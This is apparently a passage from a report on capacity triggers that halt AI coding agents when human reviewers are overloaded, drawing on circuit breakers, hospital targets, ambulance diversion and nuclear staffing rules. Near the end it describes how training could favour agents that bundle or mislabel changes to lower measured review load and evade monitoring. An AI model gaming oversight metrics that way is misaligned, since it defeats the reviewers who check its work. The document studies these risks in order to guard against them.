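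Incidents can also show whether the capacity limit is set correctly. If faults that reviewers should have caught keep causing damage at 70% utilisation, the team may have overestimated how much its reviewers can check, or the faults may be too hard to spot at any pace. To help tell which, a second reviewer could recheck those changes with plenty of time. If the second reviewer finds the faults easily, the team should lower the limit. If not, halting the agents more often won't help, and the team needs better tests or different reviewers.

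## Keeping the trigger from being gamed

People who want their agents to keep running have reason to work around a capacity trigger. They may rush work in before a halt they expect, alter the figures that set off the trigger, or change the work so that the figures no longer capture it. Most of the evidence on rushing comes from stock markets and most on altered figures from English hospitals, where people rather than AI agents did the gaming.

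### Rushing to beat a halt

The US trading halt mentioned earlier, which follows a 7% fall in the S&P 500, is the first of three levels. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by exchanges and trading firms, describes the other two. A fall of 13% stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The first two halts do not apply from 3:25 p.m. Traders can see how close each limit is, much as developers can when a dashboard shows the backlog.

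In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) argued that such a limit can help cause the price fall that triggers it. His model includes traders who need to sell for reasons such as raising cash. Normally they spread their sales over time. As the price nears the limit, they risk being unable to sell later, so they sell more now, which pushes the price closer to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

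*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives a second reason to sell before a halt. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever the news, so they want to hold fewer shares as one approaches, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. In S&P 500 futures data from 2013 to 2020, prices became more volatile and trading heavier as the index approached a circuit-breaker limit. This fits the paper's model, but prices are usually volatile during steep falls anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the breaker contributed.

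In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5%, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7%. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, reports that on January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5% by 1:12 p.m. and 7% by 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it fell 5% by 9:42 a.m. and 7% by 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day and said it had amplified volatility, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland's institute BOFIT.

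The two limits were so close together that, after the first halt, a small further fall was enough to end trading for the day. US exchanges had a milder version of this problem in October 1997, when their first halt came after a fall of only 4.5% and a second halt closed the market 24 minutes after it reopened. They later raised both limits.

Jian and colleagues found that sudden price jumps became more likely as China's index neared a limit, but not in a comparison period without the breaker. The probability of a further fall and the ordinary level of volatility stayed about the same, so the magnet effect appeared in only one of the three forms they tested. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that the halts failed to calm the market. The breaker was probably not the only cause of the turmoil, though. BOFIT points out that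 a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), which examined limits on individual shares, found that trading calmed down as a share neared its limit.

US trading reached the 7% limit on four days in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, at 7% or 13%. On March 11 the index fell 6.07%, then rose again without reaching 7%. On March 16 it reopened after the first halt and fell as far as 12.18% without reaching 13%. On the other three halt days it kept falling after trading resumed, to between 8% and 10% below the previous close, which suggests that the sellers were not just trying to sell before the halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive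 trading just before the halts.

Both findings come from bodies that represent the exchanges, which run the breakers. March 2020 was also a weak test because traders had little time to rush. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, one of them after one second. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, where the incentive to hurry should be strongest because the halt lasts for the rest of the day.

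A magnet effect seems most likely when the limit is tight and the halt is long. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article from MIT's business school, reports Chen's advice to set wider limits in markets that are normally volatile. Chen also suggests looking for direct evidence that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone.

### The same rush in a review queue

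Suppose the team of six has 195 changes waiting, a day short of its trip point of 225. Developers see this on a dashboard and have their agents submit 60 half-finished changes at once. The backlog jumps to 255 and the halt starts a day early. The reviewers then need 1.2 days instead of 1 to reach the reset point of 75, and probably longer because half-finished changes are harder to review.

A queue is in one respect more exposed than a market to a rush before the halt, because a falling price attracts buyers who may stop the fall, while nothing comparable shrinks a growing backlog. But developers have less to lose than traders, since a change that misses the cut-off waits another day or so, while a trader who cannot sell may lose money every minute. The rush also mostly consists of changes being submitted earlier, so fewer should arrive after the halt. And agents have no reason to hurry unless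 their training or the people running them give them one.

The team can reduce the incentive further by throttling the agents gradually, so that developers have no single cutoff to rush to beat. It can also review changes in order of importance instead of order of arrival, although somebody then has to rank them and developers may exaggerate how important theirs are. Hiding the backlog would also prevent a deliberate rush, but then nobody could plan around a halt.

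Another option is to base the trigger on a measure harder to push over the limit. In a mathematical model, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* found that a halt based on volatility had weaker side effects than one based on price. A review team could similarly require high utilisation as well as a large backlog before stopping the agents completely. A one-off burst of half-finished work would then be less likely to cause a halt, but the team would respond more slowly to a real surge.

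### England's four-hour target

From December 2004, English hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the threshold to 95% in 2010. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, report that in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for every late patient, roughly twice what it earned from an average one. Some managers lost their jobs over poor waiting times.

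Departures soon clustered just before the four-hour deadline. At 15 hospital trusts, the share of patients who left the emergency department in the 20 minutes before it rose from 4.7% in 2003 to 8.4% in 2006. Among elderly patients, the share rose from 7.4% to 17.3%.

Staff may have produced this cluster by falsifying the times, moving patients elsewhere without helping them, or treating them sooner. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* warns that when hospitals report meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell good performance from gaming.

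The official figures were probably too favourable in the early years. In 2004–05 hospitals reported dealing with 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had spent less than four hours there. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

Gruber and colleagues had better data for April 2011 to March 2013, covering 24.7 million visits. They looked for false entries by checking whether waiting times ended in some digits more often than others. Genuine times should end in each digit equally often, so an uneven pattern may mean that staff invented some of them. By this test, staff had miscoded less than 1% of records. Nearly a quarter of hospitals also missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12. If falsifying times had been easy and common, those hospitals could have avoided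 their fines.

The researchers then estimated what waits would have looked like without the target. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of patients leaving in each ten-minute interval, leaving out the period from 3 hours to 6 hours 40 minutes, and used the curve to fill in that period. The difference between the curve and the actual departures gave the target's effect on waits. A related calculation gave its effects on treatment and deaths:

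- Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the department on average. Those whom the target moved from after the deadline to before it spent 59 minutes less.
- Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been a way to stop the clock, since these patients received little further treatment, but they raised payments for inpatient care by about 5%.
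- Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%.

Shorter waits seem to explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do. The effects on deaths and waits both varied with how ill patients were. The effect on deaths hardly varied with how crowded the wards were, although crowding did change how many extra patients doctors admitted.

The estimates assume that the patients whom doctors hurried through resembled those who still waited longer than four hours. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups on characteristics such as age and found little difference. The estimates also use a hospital with the same staff and computers but no deadline as the comparison, so they don't measure everything that changed after 2004. Staff did distort some decisions to meet the target, but even with these limits, the study is good evidence that many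 patients were treated sooner and that some of them lived because of it.

The target worked partly because speed helps emergency patients. A similar deadline would help a software team less, because a fast review is of little use if the reviewer misses the fault. A deadline also can't make up for a lack of capacity. Hospitals last met the 95% standard nationally in 2013–14, and in 2025–26 they dealt with only 74.9% of patients in time, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026).

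A team whose trigger uses backlog age should look for a similar cluster of decisions just before the age limit and, if it finds one, have someone recheck a sample of them. A developer can also close an old change and reopen it to restart its clock. The log should keep the original arrival time when a change is reopened, though this may not catch a change that the developer has rewritten and submitted as new.

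### Averages that hide a bad day

A limit on an average can allow serious overload without anyone falsifying a record. Suppose a hospital is allowed at most four patients per nurse, averaged over two wards with five nurses each. If one ward has 15 patients and the other has 25, the average is four and the hospital complies, although each nurse on the second ward has five patients. Averaging over shifts can hide a badly staffed night in the same way.

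Averaging gives hospitals useful flexibility, but the longer the averaging period, the more overload it can hide. If the team of six receives 60 changes a day from Monday to Wednesday and 210 a day on Thursday and Friday, its utilisation for the week is 0.8, as planned, even though it is 1.4 on each of the last two days.

Daily limits for each area of expertise would reveal this, as well as the overload of the two payment specialists in the earlier example. These limits would also trip more often by chance, so the team could throttle the agents when a daily limit trips and halt them only if the overload lasts longer.

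### Work that escapes the count

The simplest way to get around a limit on the number of changes is to make each change bigger. Suppose agents that submit 180 average changes a day start combining them in threes. Reviewers now receive 60 changes, so a trigger that counts changes shows utilisation of 0.4. If each bundle takes as long to review as its parts did, the work still takes 36 hours and true utilisation is still 1.2.

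Counting hours is the natural defence, but the estimates have to rise with the size of the change. Under the team's two categories, even a hard change counts as only 26 minutes, so the 60 bundles would count as at most 26 hours. That is a utilisation of 0.87, which would hide the overload. Adding up the review times of the parts would give a better estimate, but it would still be too low for a short change with wide effects, such as a one-line edit to the rules that decide who can log in.

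Developers can also label hard changes as routine. At the usual mix, 180 changes include 54 hard ones. If developers call half of those routine, the trigger counts 27 hours of work instead of 36, and utilisation appears to be 0.9. Automatic approval of low-risk changes makes this more tempting, because a change labelled routine can then skip human review.

The team can recheck a random sample of the changes labelled routine. In this example, 27 of those 153 changes are really hard, so a daily sample of ten has an 87% chance of including at least one. If only three were mislabelled, the chance would be about 18%. At six minutes per check, the sample takes an hour a day, or about 3% of the team's review time. It needs to be random because developers who knew which changes would be checked could label only those correctly. Some disagreements over labels will be honest, so it makes sense to ask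 questions about a wrong label before blaming anyone.

The third tactic is to move work to a queue that nobody measures. Inspectors found that some English hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. In 2003 a parliamentary committee reported that a hospital had met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

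Patients may also keep waiting elsewhere after the clock stops. In May 2026 an average of 669 patients were waiting in ward corridors during any 24-hour period, according to the National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*. Hospitals may not have moved them there to meet the target, but a figure that covers only the emergency department would not show whether they had.

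Developers could also keep changes in draft, send them privately to a friendly reviewer or merge them through another team's codebase. The team can detect this by comparing the number of changes the agents finish with the number that enter review. Suppose the agents' logs show 900 finished changes in a week, while reviewers finished 750 and the backlog grew by 90. The agents may have discarded the remaining 60, or someone may have merged them without review. The comparison requires logging on every route into the codebase, and it misses anything the agents do outside the company's systems.

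### Matching defences to tactics

Several of these defences fail if the people judged on output also control the measurements. English hospitals recorded the times that the government judged them on. In a software company, a manager whose bonus depends on new features should not set the standard review times or decide which changes count as routine and which to leave out of the backlog. A security or audit team could make these decisions instead. This would take staff time, and outsiders know the code less well, so they would still need to ask developers how difficult the work is.

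If managers praise reviewers only for keeping the queue short, reviewers have a reason to rush approvals. Managers should therefore judge reviewers' speed together with how many seeded errors they catch.

| Tactic | Defence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rushing work in before a halt | Throttle gradually and review by importance | Someone has to rank the work | Developers exaggerate importance |
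| Restarting a change's clock | Keep the original arrival time | Changes to the logging software | Rewritten changes that look new |
| Averaging busy and quiet periods | Set daily limits for each area of expertise | More false trips | Overload within a day |
| Bundling changes | Count hours, with estimates that rise with size | Regular timing of reviews | Short changes with wide effects |
| Calling hard work routine | Recheck labels at random | About an hour a day for ten labels | Rare mislabelling |
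| Using an unmeasured queue | Compare agents' output with reviewed work | Logging every route into the codebase | Work outside the company's systems |
| Approving in a hurry | Read speed together with seeded-error results | Writing and reviewing the seeds | Slow results in a small team |
| Adjusting the figures to protect output | Have people not judged on output do the measuring | Staff time and less knowledge of the code | Reliance on developers' descriptions |
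| Training agents in ways that favour low load readings | Keep load figures out of rewards | Separate software has to pace the agents | Rewards that depend on approval |

The last row covers the agents themselves, whose output can use up reviewers' attention whether or not anyone intends it to. Reid and colleagues compare both oversight saturation and monitoring evasion by agents to malfunctions that AI safety researchers study in single systems.

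Developers often train agents by rewarding results. If the reward includes a low backlog or an absence of halts, training may favour agents that bundle their changes or label them as routine, since both lower the measured load without reducing the reviewers' work. Developers should therefore leave the load figures out of the reward. The agents then have no incentive to pace themselves, so separate software has to decide when they may start a task.

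This does not remove the incentive completely. An agent rewarded for each approved change still benefits when a tired reviewer approves a bad one. Developers can reduce that benefit by basing part of the reward on later checks by a second reviewer who has plenty of time, but those checks also take review hours and can cover only a sample of the work.

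## Estimating what a halt costs

A capacity trigger can work exactly as designed and still cost more than it saves. A rough estimate of the cost has three parts:

cost of a halt = work refused or delayed × value lost per item + restart cost + harm caused by stopping.

When an item comes back later, the value lost is the loss per day of delay times the number of days, while an item that never comes back loses its full value. The team can add up these losses and compare the total with the harm it would expect from continuing with weakened review.

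### The team of six, in dollars

In the earlier full-halt example, the agents submit 180 changes a day and stop for one day in every six, so the halt turns away 180 changes per cycle, or 30 a day on average. Suppose an average change is worth $100, a day's delay costs $5 per change, and staff time costs $100 an hour. These prices are invented, but they show how the estimate works:

- The refused changes were worth 180 × $100 = $18,000.
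- The 900 accepted changes wait about a day each, while hurried reviewers would have nearly emptied the queue. That delay costs 900 × $5 = $4,500.
- Restarting the agents takes nine hours of staff time, or $900.
- Stopping does no other harm, provided the agents wait in a safe state.

The total is $23,400, or $3,900 a day.

This estimate again assumes that 5% of changes are faulty and that reviewers catch 80% of those when they are careful but 60% when they hurry. With the halt, the team reviews 900 changes and misses 9 faulty ones. Without it, the team hurries through 1,080 and misses 21.6. The halt prevents 12.6 missed faults, so it breaks even if each missed fault costs $23,400 / 12.6, or about $1,860.

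The halt costs less if the refused work returns. Suppose the surge ends after six days and the agents then submit 120 changes a day. The team can then take in the 180 refused changes at 30 a day. They arrive three and a half days late on average, so refusing them costs $3,150 instead of $18,000. The backlog stays at the reset point of 75 during those six days, so another 900 changes wait half a day each, at a cost of $2,250. With the earlier waits and the restart, the total is $10,800. The team reviews the same changes whether or not it halts, so the halt prevents 10.8 missed faults and breaks even if each missed fault would cost $1,000.

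| Share of faults hurried reviewers catch | Break-even cost of a missed fault if refused work is lost | Break-even cost if it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% (no drop) | $13,000 | Halting never pays |
| 70% | $3,250 | $2,000 |
| 60% | $1,860 | $1,000 |
| 40% | $1,000 | $500 |

In the first row, the halt prevents faults only by stopping work. If each missed fault cost $13,000, the agents' work would lose money even under careful review, because one change in 100 would contain a missed fault, for an average loss of $130 per change.

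Refused work can be made up later only if the load falls. If the agents keep submitting 180 changes a day, the backlog grows by 180 changes every six days, and most of it is effectively lost.

The cost of a missed fault is the hardest figure to estimate because it depends on rare disasters. If one missed fault in 500 causes a $500,000 outage, those outages add $1,000 to the average cost of a missed fault. A team that misses 1.5 faults per working day would have such an outage about every 16 months, so last year's incident reports could easily contain none.

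The same figures can go into the earlier rule for weighing false trips against missed overloads. If a missed fault costs $4,000 and refused work returns, a halt costs $10,800 whether or not review has weakened. It prevents $43,200 of harm if review has weakened, so it is worth its cost when the chance of that is above 25%.

### When hospitals turn ambulances away

The best measurements of harm caused by stopping come from hospitals. A crowded emergency department can temporarily divert ambulances to other hospitals. *Ending Ambulance Diversion in Massachusetts* (Burke, 2010) cites an estimate that US departments diverted about 501,000 ambulances in 2003, roughly one a minute.

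*Association between ambulance diversion and survival among patients with acute myocardial infarction* (Shen and Hsia, 2011) linked Medicare records of heart-attack patients in four California counties to daily logs of ambulance diversion. The main analysis covered 11,625 patients admitted between 2000 and 2005. It compared patients whose nearest emergency department was diverting ambulances that day with patients who had the same nearest department on a day when it was not.

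When the nearest department had diverted ambulances for at least 12 of the 24 hours, 19% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 15% when it had not diverted any. After adjustment, the difference was 3.24 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 5.88). A gap of about three points remained after a year. The difference was not statistically significant for shorter diversions.

If diversion caused the whole difference, it would account for about 67 deaths among the 2,060 patients in the longest-diversion group. But hospitals divert for longest when they are most crowded, and crowding can harm patients even without diversion. The study also recorded whether the nearest department was diverting, not whether it had turned away that particular patient. A follow-up, *Ambulance diversion associated with reduced access to cardiac technology* (Shen and Hsia, 2015), suggests that one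 way diversion could do harm is by sending patients to hospitals with less equipment for treating hearts.

A diverted patient still needs treatment, so diversion mainly moves the work to other hospitals. *Is Inpatient or Emergency Department Crowding a Greater Driver to Ambulance Diversion* (Hsia, Sarkar and Shen, 2018) examined 208 California hospitals from 2005 to 2012. On days when a hospital diverted ambulances, it did so for 44% longer if the next-closest department was diverting for 12 hours or more. Some of that difference may come from a shared cause, such as a flu outbreak that fills both hospitals.

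Hospitals can also make things worse by diverting ambulances to protect themselves. Kellogg Insight's *When Hospitals Turn Away Ambulances* (2012) describes a model by Sarang Deo and Itai Gurvich in which each of two hospitals starts diverting early because it expects the other's overflow. When both divert, the benefit of sharing patients disappears. Deo and Gurvich suggest allowing diversion only when a department has no free beds. Software teams that pass work to one another could have the same problem if each sets a low trip point to keep out the others' overflow.

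### The shortage behind the diversions

When an emergency department went on diversion, the shortage was often elsewhere in the hospital. Hsia and colleagues found that, on days with diversion, having 10% more patients on the wards was associated with 5% more hours of diversion, while having 10% more emergency patients was associated with only 0.7% more. The likely reason is that patients who need a ward bed stay in the emergency department until one is free.

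Diversion may also have made the shortage easier to tolerate. According to San Diego County's summary of a 2009 study by Handel and McConnell, hospital revenue was $93,000 a week higher during high diversion than during mild diversion. Full hospitals earn well, so this doesn't prove that diversion itself was profitable, but the hospitals did not bear the cost of the longer ambulance journeys. In KFF Health News' *Heart-Attack Patients More Likely To Die After Ambulances Are Diverted*, Ross Elliott of the California Ambulance Association, whose members' crews made those journeys, called diversion "a crutch that allows hospitals to understaff".

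Massachusetts spent a decade asking hospitals to limit ambulance diversion, then banned it from January 1, 2009, except when a disaster inside the hospital made the emergency department unusable. Critics expected worse crowding and queues of ambulances outside. *The effect of an ambulance diversion ban* (Burke, Joyce and colleagues, 2013) found that nine Boston-area emergency departments received 3.6% more patients after the ban, but admitted patients spent 10.4 minutes less in the department and ambulances left 2.2 minutes sooner. *No diversion in Western Massachusetts* (Rathlev, Blank and colleagues, 2013) found no clinically significant change in patient numbers or length of stay.

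The hospitals had six months' notice and used it to free beds. Burke describes them running blood tests earlier so that doctors could discharge patients sooner, and adding nurse practitioners to help with discharges. *Minimizing ED Waiting Times and Improving Patient Flow and Experience of Care* (Sayah, Rogers and colleagues, 2014) reports that Cambridge Hospital, which had previously diverted for 148 hours a quarter, had already stopped by April 2007 after redesigning how patients moved through its emergency department. Patient numbers rose by 11%, and the average stay fell from 204 minutes to 132.

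It is less clear how many patients diversion had been moving. In *Ambulance diversion and ED destination by race/ethnicity*, Hanchate, Baker and colleagues (2022) expected the ban to send more older patients to the emergency department most commonly used in their area. Instead, the share who went there fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to the trend in 18 other states. Either diversion had moved fewer patients than the researchers assumed, or something else changed where ambulances went.

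The evidence is consistent with a shortage of ward beds that hospitals could partly fix, and that diversion moved from one hospital to another. It doesn't show that the ban saved lives, because these studies measured waits and destinations rather than deaths. A review team should likewise find out where its shortage is before halting everything. If only the two payment specialists are behind, stopping every agent prevents work that the other four reviewers could have checked.

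### Pausing the search for software flaws

Halting a system doesn't always remove the danger. AI now finds security flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers can fix them. Pausing the search would ease the maintainers' workload, but the flaws would still be there for attackers to find.

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its models to look for flaws, had produced 37,966 findings by November 2, 2026. Anthropic lists some of them in a public ledger. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only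 15 fixes.

Those figures overstate the gap. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws with a published fix, about one in eight of the 5,087 the company had reported. The 629 include some flaws whose maintainers never replied to the report. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws. Still, both counts leave a large backlog, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

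The people who check findings before maintainers see them are also short of time. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

Some programmes have stopped taking reports. Google suspended rewards for flaws in its open-source software until 2027 because automated submissions, most of them invalid, had increased (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about its software supply chain. The Internet Bug Bounty, which companies fund jointly, also paused new submissions (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*).

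The harm from such a pause depends on what is already in the queue. Suppose a project's maintainers can fix ten flaws a month and have 100 waiting. Another month of searching would add 200 reports but wouldn't help them fix flaws any faster, so the main benefit is that some of the new flaws may be more urgent than those already waiting. If one flaw in 100 is critical, pausing the search for a month delays the repair of two critical flaws by about a month. It would be better to keep searching and hold back the minor reports.

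That requires someone to pick out the critical flaws, and the AI's own ratings are not reliable enough. Of 1,752 findings that Anthropic's model rated high or critical, human assessors confirmed that severity for only 62.4%. As a partial solution, curl's maintainers have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public since October 26, like ordinary bugs, which leaves more capacity in their confidential process for serious ones.

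Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers can run the same models as defenders but probably also struggle to tell which findings are real. Attackers may therefore have a similar backlog, which would make a short pause less dangerous, though still risky.

Delaying a security fix becomes more dangerous once the flaw is public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. The worst time to halt is therefore after a fix appears in public code but before users receive it. A capacity trigger should let agents finish and release security fixes, and reserve reviewers' time for checking them. Maintainers may also soon have less time to prepare fixes, because Anthropic plans to cut its usual 90-day disclosure period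 to 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

### Alternatives to halting

The team of six has 36 hours of review work a day but can do only 30. The table compares ways to handle the six-hour daily shortfall over six days, using the same assumptions about faults.

| Option | Daily review work and capacity | Missed faults in six days | When it helps |
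| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on in a hurry | 36 hours of work squeezed into 30 | 21.6 | – |
| Halt at the trip point | Work falls to 30 hours on average | 9 | At once |
| Hire three reviewers | Capacity rises to 45 hours | 10.8 | After months |
| Skip some routine changes | Work falls to 30 hours | 13.7 to 25.2 | Within days |
| Let AI review first | Work falls to 30 hours if a third of changes still need a full review | Depends on the AI | Within weeks |
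| Split hard changes in two | Work falls to 30.6 hours or rises to 39.6 | About 11 if reviewers can stay careful | Within days |
| Make releases reversible | No change | 21.6, but most do less harm | Within weeks |

Hiring is cheaper than halting if the overload lasts. Three more reviewers at $800 a day each cost $14,400 over six days, compared with $23,400 for the halts. But they take months to find and train, and their training uses some of the existing reviewers' time. Borrowing developers from other work is faster but delays that work.

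Risk-based sampling means checking all the risky changes and only some of the others. The 54 hard changes a day take 23.4 hours, which leaves time for 66 of the 126 routine ones. If only 1% of routine changes are faulty, skipping the other 60 raises the number of missed faults to 13.7. If routine changes are as likely to be faulty as hard ones, the number is 25.2, which is worse than hurrying through everything. The team should therefore measure how often its routine changes are faulty before it stops checking some of them.

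An AI reviewer that halves the time for each review would cut the work to 30 hours if no more than a third of changes also needed a full review. Developers have had mixed experiences so far, and an AI reviewer may miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Filtering out invalid work may be easier. The bug-bounty company HackerOne says in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* that about 25% of reports on its platform are valid, and it uses AI for the first round of sorting. A perfect filter could spare its analysts the other three-quarters, but a real one may also discard reports of genuine flaws.

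Smaller changes help only if reviewers can understand each part separately. Splitting a 26-minute change into two 10-minute reviews almost eliminates the overload, but if reviewers have to learn the background twice and each half takes 15 minutes, the overload gets worse.

The company can reduce the average cost of a missed fault, though not the number of faults, by releasing each change to a few users first and keeping a quick way to undo it. If that cuts the average from $4,000 to $800, it falls below both break-even figures for reviewers who catch 60% of faults, and halting would cost more than it saves. But nobody can undo a leak of customers' data, so changes that could cause one still need careful review.

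A halt is the fastest of these options but one of the most expensive to keep using, so it suits a sudden surge in review work better than a lasting shortage of reviewers.

### If people learn to go around review

Frequent halts may lead people to bypass review altogether. A developer whose work stops every week has a reason to use the unmeasured queues described earlier, and may keep using them after the halt ends.

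This is a serious objection, because an unreviewed change is more dangerous than a hurriedly reviewed one. In the worked example, if developers merged all 180 refused changes without review, nine more faults would get through in six days, bringing the total to 18, still below the 21.6 from hurrying. But if another 90 changes that would have had a careful review also skipped it, only a tenth of the changes the team accepts, halting would be no safer than carrying on.

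But people also get around review when nothing halts them, as they did at the company where reviewers' load doubled. The pressure would remain without the trigger, and a halt at least makes the shortage of reviewers obvious.

A throttle and some review time reserved for urgent work would give people less reason to bypass review. If the trigger still trips every six days for months, the team should hire more reviewers.

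To see whether halts encourage bypasses, the team can compare how many changes reach the codebase without review in weeks with and without a halt. If the difference approaches a tenth of the accepted work, on top of the refused changes, the halts are probably no longer making the code safer.

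## Deciding who may halt and restart, and what current rules require

If developers can restart halted agents whenever they like, a capacity trigger is only a warning. A company therefore has to decide who can stop the agents, who can restart them and who can overrule the trigger.

### Automatic trips and human decisions

An automatic trip halts work at once, without anyone's approval. Suppose the team of six needs a manager to approve each halt, and the manager takes two days to answer. The backlog grows from 225 changes to 285 in that time, and the reviewers then need 1.4 days instead of 1 to bring it back to 75. A manager whose bonus depends on output also has a reason to delay. Anyone who orders a halt has to defend it, as the FAA did in 2025 when critics suspected a political motive. A limit that the company set in advance is easier to defend.

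An automatic trigger responds only to what it measures. A reviewer may notice colleagues skimming weeks before there are enough seeded errors to confirm it. It makes sense to let any reviewer stop new tasks by hand as well, since a mistaken halt of that kind wastes little work. Some reviewers may call a halt too readily because it gives them a rest, but the company can check the readings afterwards, which is safer than requiring proof before the agents stop.

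Whoever controls the restart effectively sets the reset point. If a manager restarts the agents while the backlog is still well above the official reset point, they stop more often and changes wait longer, as in the earlier comparison of limits, even though the official limits haven't changed. If the restart instead needs a signature that arrives a day late, the reviewers finish the remaining 75 changes in half a day and then have nothing to do, which lowers the team's average from 150 changes a day to 142.

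The agents can restart automatically at the reset point after an ordinary overload. But if a reviewer called the halt because of doubts about quality, a named person should decide whether to restart, since a short queue doesn't resolve those doubts.

### Overrides that expire

A company will sometimes have good reason to keep the agents running during an overload, such as a legal deadline. A one-day override adds 30 changes to the backlog, about a fifth of a day's work for the reviewers. If the manager renews it every morning for ten days, the backlog reaches 525 changes, or 3.5 days of work. An override should therefore expire automatically, and a renewal should need approval from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the agents' output.

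Whoever approves an override should first write down the reason, the current readings and when the override will end. Someone should later add what happened to the backlog and detection. After a year, these records would help show whether the limits are too strict or managers are trading careful review for output.

Reviewers also need protection if they are to use their power to stop the agents. At a minimum, their managers shouldn't count halts against them in appraisals, and they should be able to complain to someone outside the product team. Nobody has tested these arrangements with AI agents, but US nuclear plants have worked under similar rules for decades.

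### How nuclear plants do it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors under rules in the Code of Federal Regulations that combine automatic halts with human ones. Automatic devices must correct an abnormal condition, such as rising pressure, before it reaches a safety limit. Slower problems come under "limiting conditions for operation", which define the lowest equipment performance that still allows safe operation. When a plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, its staff must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the plant's technical specifications allow.

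The NRC's *Subsequent Renewed Facility Operating License* for Peach Bottom Unit 3, a reactor in Pennsylvania, includes such specifications. One covers the standby liquid control system, which can stop the nuclear reaction by injecting boron if the control rods fail. The system has two subsystems. If one breaks, the staff normally have seven days to repair it. If both break, they have eight hours to get one working. If they miss the deadline, they must reach hot shutdown within 12 hours and cold shutdown within 36. The reactor must therefore shut down within 20 hours of losing both subsystems, even if the control rods still work and the backup has never been needed.

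The same licence treats an overdue inspection much like a failed one. Staff may generally extend the interval between inspections by 25%. If they discover that they have missed the extended deadline, they get at least another 24 hours, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass. If they still haven't inspected it, they must treat it as failing its limiting condition, which starts the countdown to a shutdown. This is the closest nuclear equivalent to a capacity trigger, because unfinished checks alone can shut down the reactor. A company whose agents act before review could copy it by undoing any action that nobody has reviewed within a set time.

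Federal rules also set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift, which depends on how many reactors are running:

| Reactors at the site | Running | Senior operators | Operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | None | 1 | 1 |
| One | One | 2 | 2 |
| Two, with one control room | Two | 2 | 3 |
| Two, with two control rooms | Two | 3 | 4 |

At Peach Bottom, a crew may fall below its minimum size for up to two hours when someone is unexpectedly absent, as long as managers act immediately to fill the gap. Unlike the equipment rules, this clause sets no timetable for shutting down the plant. A plant that stays short of operators breaches its licence, and the NRC can penalise it.

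The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes seven lapses in following these rules between 1992 and 1994, lasting from a few seconds to 22 minutes. None led to an accident, but in some cases the agency took enforcement action against both the company and individual operators. At the Hope Creek plant, two senior operators left the control room by different exits, each believing that the other was in charge. A review team could have the same confusion over who is watching the queue, so it should name one person to watch it on each shift.

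A minimum crew requirement has the same weakness as the FAA's staffing triggers, because it counts the people present but doesn't measure their workload. The NRC introduced its table in 1983, after the Three Mile Island accident. Under its newer Part 53 rules, some plants can propose their own staffing, but they must support the numbers with an analysis of what human operators can do. Under NRC guidance, the resulting staffing should suit the operators' workload, which makes this approach much closer to measuring oversight capacity than a headcount is.

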